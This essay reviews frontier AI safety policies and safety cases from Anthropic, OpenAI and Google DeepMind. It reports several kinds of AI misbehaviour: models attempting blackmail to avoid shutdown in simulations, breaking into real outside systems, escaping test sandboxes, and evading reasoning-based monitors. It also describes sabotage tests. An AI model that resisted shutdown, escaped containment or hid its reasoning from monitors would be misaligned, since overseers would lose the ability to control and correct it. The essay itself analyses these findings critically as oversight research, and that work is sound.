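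Anthropic does not promise to delay if several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless. This is probably the most likely situation, and also the one where a pause would hurt the company most. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, which is close to the threshold.

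The new policy also reverses the 2023 position on other companies' models. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that others already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic must get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold it accountable. It must also acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

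The change is clearest for the most expensive safeguard. In 2024 Anthropic expected to require security against state-level thieves once a model could dramatically speed up AI research. In 2026 it recommends security of roughly that strength for the industry, and itself plans to carry out ambitious research projects on security.

The new policy is closer to a safety case in one respect. Anthropic used to list specific controls, but it now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" against each danger. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months on models it has already trained. Overall, the policy has moved from promises made before training towards explanations given afterwards.

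Competitive pressure best explains why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and the company more or less says so. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep the tests flexible, but not to keep training without adequate safeguards. Anthropic announced a complete rewrite and published its reasoning, so outsiders can easily see what changed, but they can't check its prediction that pausing alone would make the world less safe.

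Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though this did not commit it to pausing. In May it changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The 2026 policy also requires Anthropic to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The company does not consider these goals binding, but says it will grade its own progress and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the roadmap by date, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original wording of goals the company has completed, changed or dropped.

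One of the first goals, set on 19 February 2026, was to develop an internal red-teaming method by 1 January 2027 that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's existing bug bounty combined. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The bounty pays outsiders who find ways past Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. To judge whether it had met the goal, Anthropic would write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants' findings. It had moderate confidence that it would succeed.

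Anthropic announced that it had completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. The comparison covered 24 pairs, each combining one of eight questions that the classifiers should have stopped the model from answering with one of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

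Anthropic had published the goal two months before the first of these bounties began, so it could not have chosen the general standard to fit the result. The goal specified the opponent, the deadline and the form of the assessment, but not the questions, the scoring method or the margin of victory, and Anthropic judged the result itself. The original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the announcement mentions only biological ones. The comparison was also with the best human submission in each pair. If a crowd found twenty different ways past a classifier and the system found one slightly better way, the crowd's findings would arguably be more substantial together.

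A result of 23 wins and no losses would probably hold under most reasonable changes to the scoring, but outsiders can't check this until Anthropic publishes the details, which it says it plans to do. In effect, the company preregistered its hypothesis but not its analysis. The result is useful either way, because a developer that can red-team its safeguards in two days can do so several times before a release.

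The other completed or abandoned goals had more mixed results.

| Goal | What Anthropic did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | Finished it on time, then decided not to set a follow-up goal | Other internal processes would keep the work moving |
| Start ambitious research projects on security | Started two, postponed the first stage of one from May to September, then called them "broadly achieved" without having focused on physical security | More urgent security work needed the resources |
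| Propose policies for governments by 1 July | Counted its Advanced AI Framework as meeting the goal on 8 July | None needed, since it had not changed the goal |
| Check that training follows Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave, by 1 October | Retired the goal on 19 October, having tested its arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it intended | It was reconsidering which alignment goals worked best |

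Anthropic openly said that it delayed the security project because of cost. The retired goal is harder to classify. The company had stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data after learning that the checks found nothing its existing reviews had missed, which counts as new knowledge. But it also admitted doing less adversarial testing than planned, and it withdrew the goal less than three weeks after the deadline. A suspicious reader could call this a missed target and cite the original wording as support. The archive works rather like Zhang's locked files for AI experiments, though Anthropic controls the pages and could in principle edit them.

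Outsiders can follow the roadmap more easily than the earlier thresholds. But if Anthropic misses a goal, it faces only some embarrassment, and none of the goals requires it to delay training or releasing a model.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies had earlier allowed their safety requirements to change in response to competitors. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model could create new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks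 have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the other developer.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Its early warning tests are supposed to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. In the February 2025 version, the company said its decision to adopt the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. In September 2025 it extended its safety case reviews from public releases to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

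OpenAI's condition is in some ways stricter than Anthropic's, because OpenAI has to wait for a competitor to release a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic loosened its policy in anticipation of a problem. When companies in the same market all add exceptions based on what competitors do, competition is a more convincing explanation than separate discoveries about risk. Policies on military work changed in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to prohibit it and gradually reversed their bans between 2024 and 2026.

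### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in a sale that raised over $81 billion, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

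The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the mathematician Peter Scholze, and Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned about AI. Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, also signed, as did founders of other AI companies. They presumably disagree about what Anthropic should have promised, and some may gain if it loses customers, but they could all agree that its reputation was better than its conduct deserved.

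The accusation that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate. "Quietly" is fair for March 2025, when the website summary left out the dropped commitment, and partly fair for the May change to the security standard, which Anthropic published but called minor. It doesn't fit the February 2026 rewrite, which the company announced and explained at length. Anthropic had also promised more than its competitors, so it had more to weaken. If critics punish only the companies that break ambitious promises, other companies will learn to promise less. But according to the statement, Anthropic benefited from its promises, so it is fair to hold the company to them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi similarly writes that many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions.

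### The case for flexible commitments

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic, defends the rewrite. It says the company could always revise its policy and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, though people easily got the impression that the commitments were binding. That account is generous to the 2023 version, whose only stated exception of this kind was for an extreme emergency. By 2025, the policy did allow Anthropic to loosen its rules because of other developers' weaker precautions.

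Anthropic's experience also gives a practical reason for flexibility. Within about a year, it had decided that its first self-replication threshold was too low, that nobody could measure its safety buffer, and that its fixed tests were going out of date. Had it been unable to change the policy, it would have spent time and money on rules that did little for safety. A company that expects to have to keep every promise may also make only very weak ones. Early commitments can be useful even if the company later drops them. The need to meet ASL-3 pushed Anthropic to build its safeguards, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

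These arguments support changing tests and thresholds more strongly than they support dropping the promise to stop. A company can learn that a test was badly designed and explain what it learned. But if it drops a promise to pause because pausing has become expensive, the main thing it has learned is that the promise was about to limit what it could do.

Anthropic could keep most of this flexibility and still remove much of the suspicion by changing when its revisions take effect. It promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It could instead promise that a looser rule will never apply to a model already in training. The May 2025 security standard would then have applied only to models after Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic's security did not meet the old standard, it would have had to improve its security, delay the release,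 or say publicly that it was breaking its own policy.

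## Risk reports on models already trained

Anthropic now has to publish regular risk reports on models it has already trained. It wrote its first as an exercise in 2025 and published it five months after releasing the model. In the same year, Google DeepMind published a safety argument about one of its own finished models. Both documents address the danger of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Each company could test a finished model, which gave it evidence that was unavailable before training, but it could also decide what counted as good enough after seeing how the model behaved.

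### Three arguments about scheming

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, had already set out most of the reasoning. They divide the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

A developer might argue that the model can't scheme, perhaps because it doesn't understand its situation well enough (scheming inability). The developer might also argue that a scheming model couldn't do unacceptable harm even if nobody tried to stop it (harm inability), or that safeguards would prevent such harm even if the model tried to get round them (harm control).

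Suppose a developer estimates a 50% chance that its model can scheme, a 10% chance that it will scheme if it can, and a 2% chance that its scheming leads to catastrophe. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. If the model has fooled its testers and the chance that it will scheme if able is really 40%, the risk is 1 in 250. Balesni and colleagues think present methods would very likely get such numbers wrong, and they use the formula only to organise the argument.

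The middle factor depends on alignment, or how well the model's goals match its developer's intentions. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought the science of alignment was too immature to be the main basis for a safety case, so they used evidence about alignment only to support the other arguments.

Balesni and colleagues also point out that a scheming model could do damage before public release, for example by corrupting the training data of its successor. A report published after release can assess that period only in hindsight.

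Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), a summary of the same work, reports that some public models could already scheme in a basic way, but did so visibly in their written output. Apollo Research expected the next safety cases to depend on monitoring that output and on showing that models could not disguise their reasoning or do serious harm.

### Anthropic's pilot report

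Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 for sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. The report came too late to influence the model's release in May 2025, since Anthropic finished the main draft in August and published the report in late October. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report, because Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold for automating AI research.

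The report makes three general claims. The last column gives the verdicts from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

| Claim about Claude Opus 4 | Main evidence | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Ability tests, everyday use, and similar weaknesses in earlier models | Agree |
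| It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Three tests of sabotage skills, and no known case of subtle sabotage | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations | An audit of its behaviour, and monitoring of its use | Mostly agree |

In SHADE-Arena, one of the sabotage tests, Opus 4 had to complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without getting caught. When it wrote out its reasoning before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another test it had to do badly at research on purpose, and its sabotage was often obvious. The third test required it to misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks. It did very badly at this under the most realistic conditions, but somewhat better when it could easily tell which work people were monitoring. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had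 drawn out the model's full ability in any of the three tests.

Anthropic then considered nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of future models. The general claims are most reassuring where the model would have to act often or carry out a difficult plan undetected, and less so where a single simple action would be enough, such as leaking the company's confidential information. Anthropic judged leaks the hardest of the nine to rule out, but also the furthest from an actual catastrophe.

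Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". It was moderately confident that the model lacked dangerous goals and the skill for complex, undetected sabotage. It did not estimate a probability, because it didn't think anyone understood the nine routes well enough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that it avoids the term "safety case" because it does not argue that the risk was below a level set in advance. The report has an argument, evidence and a scope, but no threshold, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure.

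### Which evidence came late

The clearest example of late evidence is a small test for leaks that Anthropic ran shortly before finishing the report. In each of 11 scenarios, Opus 4 found documents exposing serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. Anthropic ran each scenario ten times, and the model leaked nothing in any of the 110 runs. If the runs were independent and typical of real use, the true leak rate would probably be below about 3%. But if the ten runs of a scenario always came out the same way, there would be only 11 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 24%. Anthropic already knew how the model behaved in similar situations when it chose the test, and it treated the result as one consideration among several.

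The second claim also depends on a judgement made after the test. Anthropic published an early account of the SHADE-Arena results when it released the model, but its report does not compare the scores with a pass mark set before the test. The report calls them "low enough to support Claim 2 in our view". For the third claim, auditors examined copies of the model saved during training as well as the finished model, so the developer got some of the evidence while it could still act on it.

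The first claim is less open to suspicion. Anthropic had worked hard to make Opus 4 reliable, because an unreliable model is a worse product. If a company tries to get high scores and still finds frequent mistakes, it probably isn't hiding a more capable model.

Tests written after a developer collects its training data also have an advantage, because the model can't have learned their answers from that data. Most of the public datasets in the audit were created after that point. A developer that chooses its tests before training would have to keep them private or make sure they stayed out of the data.

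Anthropic was more precise about later models than about Opus 4, and listed circumstances that could invalidate the report for them. One was an improvement in reasoning worth at least three months of progress at the early-2025 rate. Another was a new method that let a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests. A third was the use of a model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. Anthropic concluded that the report also covered Claude Opus 4.1, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Although the pilot assessed Opus 4 late, it gave Anthropic a partial plan for what evidence to gather on later models.

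### What the outside reviewers found

METR read the full report, including the parts Anthropic had removed from the public version, and could ask for more evidence. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic's revisions, 3 significant and 9 minor ones remained. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Bowman says a separate team inside Anthropic also disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

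METR's most valuable question was about how much training had penalised the model for incriminating thoughts in its written reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to leave those thoughts out, and monitoring the reasoning is then no longer useful. Anthropic first told METR that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been. Anthropic blamed internal miscommunication for the mistake, revised the report, and moved away from the practice in newer models.

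No test after training could have fixed this. If Anthropic had written a preliminary safety case that relied on the model reasoning honestly, someone would have had to check before the run that the training method was compatible with honest reasoning. METR also recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, so that surprises would be easier to notice.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about what Opus 4 could do without writing anything down. Anthropic argued that a model hiding bad goals would have to plan the deception, and that Opus 4 would reveal it while planning. METR thought hiding a goal or recognising a test might be simple enough for a model to do without planning, perhaps because reinforcement learning had rewarded it. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities, but thought Anthropic had overstated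 how firmly it could rule this out.

METR was also unimpressed by exercises in which auditors found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, because those flaws were broad and easy to trigger. Anthropic later tested whether its audits would catch three versions of an internal model that it had trained to sabotage the company. These models sabotaged openly, so even catching all three would be weak evidence that an audit could catch a subtle saboteur.

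In its review, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and it interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication but did not change it.

### Google DeepMind's inability argument

Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues, does not depend on the model's goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes its two steps. First, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running, and the stealth of the best humans. Second, tests on proxy tasks indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

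The company used the same tests on its next major model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), that model solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges (the original set had five). Google DeepMind did not tie these scores to explicit criteria for acceptable risk, because the research was too new, but it recorded that the model had not reached its thresholds for misalignment.

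If a later model solved six of the 11 situational awareness challenges, Google DeepMind could say that this was too few to matter, or that the model's poor stealth was enough to make it safe. Either answer might be right, but outsiders would have no earlier standard to compare it with. In cybersecurity, where the company did have an alert threshold, Gemini 3 Pro reached it by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges. The company judged that the model was still below the dangerous level but kept extra safeguards in place.

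Google DeepMind partly filled this gap in April 2026, when it added a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that such levels cover harm that is significant but not severe, and that a model that reaches one triggers a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards. The company set this level after testing at least two models but before it had results from later ones.

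Barrett and colleagues found the first step of the argument weaker than the second. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers pointed to two accidents that required no stealth, only privileged access to a system whose ordinary checks failed. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

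This objection undermines the claim that severe harm requires great stealth, though it doesn't prove that a scheming model could do the same and escape notice for long. Because the claim is about companies and their oversight, not about Gemini, Google DeepMind could have published it for criticism before training the model and found the weakness sooner.

The reviewers also couldn't tell what the company meant by severe harm, which Google staff would use it, or whether the argument had influenced the decision to release the model. They wanted an explanation of what would invalidate the case, since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack.

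### What only a trained model can supply

Some of the evidence about Opus 4 would have been almost impossible to predict. Early saved copies sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI, probably because their training data included published transcripts from Anthropic's research on deception. Auditors noticed this during training, and Anthropic largely eliminated it.

In extreme simulations, the finished model also sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it might lock users out of their systems or email the press when it discovered serious wrongdoing. A preliminary safety case could have included self-preservation as a hazard, but only tests could show how often it occurred and that the model did not try to hide it.

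Forecasts from earlier models can also get the direction of change wrong. On the SHADE-Arena sabotage evaluation, Opus 4 did better overall than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 when neither model wrote out its reasoning. When both did, Opus 4 was much easier to catch. A developer extrapolating from general ability would have expected Opus 4 to be better at sabotage in both conditions.

Other failures appeared only after release. Anthropic's brief pre-release tests of how Opus 4 responded to users with serious delusions were mostly encouraging because the model gently disagreed. A larger study later found that the model became less reliable if the user kept insisting. This problem had little to do with sabotage, but the original tests were too short to find it.

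### The risk reports of 2026

In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rearranged the argument from its pilot report. The pilot had started with what the model could not do, while the new report started with a prediction that "any model trained under our current standard practices in the near future" was relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals, in the wording given by METR (2026). Anthropic then claimed that its alignment assessment had found no such goals, and that the model could not have undermined the assessment. It used the model's unreliability at complex tasks, previously a separate general claim, mainly to support this last claim.

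Alignment had therefore become central to the argument, although Balesni and colleagues had thought the science too immature for that in 2024. Anthropic probably had little choice, because its models were becoming too capable for it to rely mainly on their mistakes, and its safeguards were not yet strong enough to replace that argument.

The opening prediction is unusual for a report on a finished model because it also covers future models. A developer could make the same prediction in a preliminary safety case, and later audits could provide evidence against it.

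The wider risk report that Anthropic published that month also covered the dangers of automated AI research. It included separate alignment assessments of a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and of a model for government customers. Assessing these models separately was sensible because Anthropic had warned in the pilot that a small amount of further training can change a model's alignment.

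Outside review also became more regular. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the sabotage report and reviewed it again after revisions in March. Its main disagreement was again that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR (2026) also published original and updated reviews of the section on automated research, with an appendix on their differences.

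### Assumptions that failed in the 2026 incidents

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident in AISI's testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

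Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test runs. That search missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had published its February reports on Opus 4.6 without knowing about it. The early version was not the model Anthropic released, so the incident doesn't refute those reports, but it weakens any argument that relies on having seen no serious misbehaviour. METR had advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents for such arguments. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing of similar or greater severity.

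In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in the incident with clearer evidence that the target was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models' reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task, and that the models had been reckless.

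The incidents undermined Anthropic's expectation, in the pilot report, that a misbehaving model would reveal this in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. When researchers later ran one of the company's monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to classify them as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The same monitor would have caught the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely, and newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

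Anthropic had also assumed that its audits were broad enough to catch any serious pattern of bad behaviour, if not every rare failure, but the audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Once it built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. A plan written before training would almost certainly have left out this test too, so the episode is a reason to let testers add to a plan.

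Some of the older claims were still true. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence, so the incidents were not scheming as Balesni and colleagues define it. But the claim about weak abilities was out of date. Opus 4 was unreliable beyond tens of minutes of independent work, whereas the runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

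Anthropic also described a decision it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for stopping when it can't complete a task legitimately. The version trained without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Setting an alignment margin in advance might not have changed the decision, because the measured difference was so small. But the company would have had to ask whether its tests were precise enough to justify the choice.

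Anthropic has since made the new scenarios a standard part of its pre-release tests. It has also expanded its alignment training, added monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its test environment, and given METR wide access for an independent investigation. In the new cybersecurity scenario, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs. The company cautions that the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't predict how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use.

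### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is mainly a problem for evidence gathered after training, because developers can't observe a model's behaviour until they have trained it. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight of AI is likely to change, including audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after something goes wrong.

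In the pilot report, Anthropic found clear signs of evaluation awareness in about 5% of its automated audit conversations with Opus 4, and saw little change in the model's behaviour when those signs appeared. Before the outside review ended, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were showing enough evaluation awareness for the company to call it a warning sign.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 alignment tests and sees no bad behaviour. If the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if suspicion affects behaviour and the model suspected a test in 95% of the runs, only the other 50 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper limit on the failure rate in that case is about 6%. Even that limit may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

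A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, and a careful model might do this in real use as well. If it did so equally often in both, its behaviour in tests could still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. Testers therefore need to know how often the model considers this possibility during real work.

It is also unclear whether models behave better or worse when they think they are being tested. The usual worry is that they behave better. But in Anthropic's reconstruction of the cybersecurity incidents, models did severe harm only when they had written that some part of the situation was fake. A model like that could look worse in tests than in ordinary use, but it could also do real damage if it mistook a real situation for a test.

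Anthropic also tested its models in a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment for running a model, on tasks they could complete only by probing or breaking the sandbox's limits. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic believes that removing flawed training exercises helped reduce these attempts. But a model might also stay inside because it suspects a test, which weakens the evidence from a rate of zero.

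A developer could decide before training how it will treat such evidence. For example, it might decide that if the model identifies more than half of the alignment evaluations as possible tests, clean results will not count towards the claim about its goals, and the safety case will have to rely on safeguards instead. The developer will find this rule much harder to adopt if it waits until the finished model has identified nearly every run as a possible test.

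## OpenAI's safety cases before training runs

Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their arguments about scheming for models they had already trained. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed having the argument ready before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. By then its models had twice escaped their isolated environments, once during an evaluation and once during training, and a safety case for release would have come too late for either incident.

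### Two incidents and two pauses

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got out of its test sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had run the model without the usual safeguards because it expected the sandbox to contain it, according to *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in response and moved resources into safety.

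*OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), by the Chinese news agency 财联社, reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI stopped all work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The article also reports that on 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release.

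Some of that work had resumed by then, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Meanwhile, the company used smaller runs to observe how the models behaved and check its safeguards. It had also built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

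In September another model reached the internet from a training environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and announced this at almost the same time as its new guidelines. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL. OpenAI now trains them without internet access and plans to continue doing so until it trusts its safeguards.

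### What the guidelines ask for

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but developers could meet the immediate requirement with less. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

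In May 2026, OpenAI planned under its *Frontier Governance Framework* to assess the risk from models it had released and from some models in internal use that might get around oversight. The September guidelines move the safety case earlier, into training, though not to the very beginning. A model may run code and use tools during reinforcement learning, so it can do damage before the run ends. But by the time reinforcement learning starts, the developer has already chosen the model's size and paid for pretraining.

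The fullest account of the guidelines is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation has to cover three technical subjects:

- Alignment training. People and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents look for faulty exercises in which a model could score well by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
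- Containment. The team secures the sandbox and the research systems that run it, and keeps attacking both to find weaknesses. It stores tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use.
- Monitoring. The monitors should catch nearly every case of the kinds of misbehaviour that the company already knows about. Each high-priority alert has a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges it in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

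The automatic pause is a good example of a commitment a developer can make before it knows anything about the model. If the responsible person is asleep or busy, the run stops until someone decides to restart it, rather than continuing unattended.

Someone on another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and assessing the risk separately. This resembles the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed, except that the critic works for the same company. It also partly addresses Greenblatt's worry that people who have to explain why a model is safe will reason towards that conclusion. The training team has to reply to the report, but it doesn't have to satisfy the critic.

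Three senior reviewers would be able to compare the safety case, the dissent report and the reply: the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. If each has an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw and they judge independently, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time, whereas a majority will do so only 50% of the time. The advantage of a single veto over a majority vote shrinks if all three trust the same mistaken document, which is why the dissent report matters. The proposal doesn't describe any level of risk at which a reviewer must use the veto, so OpenAI would be committing itself early to a procedure but not to a risk threshold.

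The team also needs a plan to pause every affected run at once if a new finding, such as a security hole, could invalidate the safety case. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a second Chinese account, also describes the vetoes and automatic pauses, and reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. If such a model had generated data or scored answers for another model, the company could then undo the effects.

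Senior managers would be responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take both into account. This would encourage managers to look for problems if they expect credit for finding them, but it would give them a reason to classify incidents as something else if they expect blame for every one.

卜 presents the guidelines as binding requirements, but OpenAI's own wording is slightly weaker. OpenAI calls them "initial guidelines", expects them to change and is still working on a framework to codify them. Both Chinese accounts note that OpenAI had only begun to put them into practice.

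### Arguing from the conditions of training

Before a reinforcement learning run, a developer can show which networks the sandbox connects to, which data and scoring methods it will use, and who will respond to an alert, but can't measure the finished model's abilities or goals. The developer therefore has to base a safety case at this stage mainly on the training conditions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, similarly divides safeguards by stage. During research, the main safeguard is containing models in sandboxes. Alignment tests and close monitoring come with internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale comes with release. OpenAI removed internet access from training because it thought this was the responsible choice given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, whatever a particular model turned out to be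 able to do.

This makes the argument hold up better than a forecast would if the model turns out to be more capable than expected. If the developer has shown that the sandbox has no connection to the internet, a more capable model doesn't change that. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem, because whether the sandbox has a connection doesn't depend on whether the model suspects it is being tested.

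But the developer can be wrong about the conditions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed many of the connections between its training environments and the internet, and kept a few for measurement, logging and authentication. According to 凤凰网科技, it later had AI agents attack the remaining services, and they found weaknesses in nearly all of them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several more vulnerabilities in its internal systems. A safety case that relied on containment in August would probably have been wrong, and exposing the error would not have required a sudden jump in ability.

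Tests like these find only what current agents and testers can find, so a stronger model might find more. The safest claims rely on the model having nothing to exploit. For example, a claim that a model can't reach the internet is safer if it has no connection than if it has a filtered one, which it might get through. OpenAI moved in this direction when it cut off internet access, which presumably limits what its models can practise.

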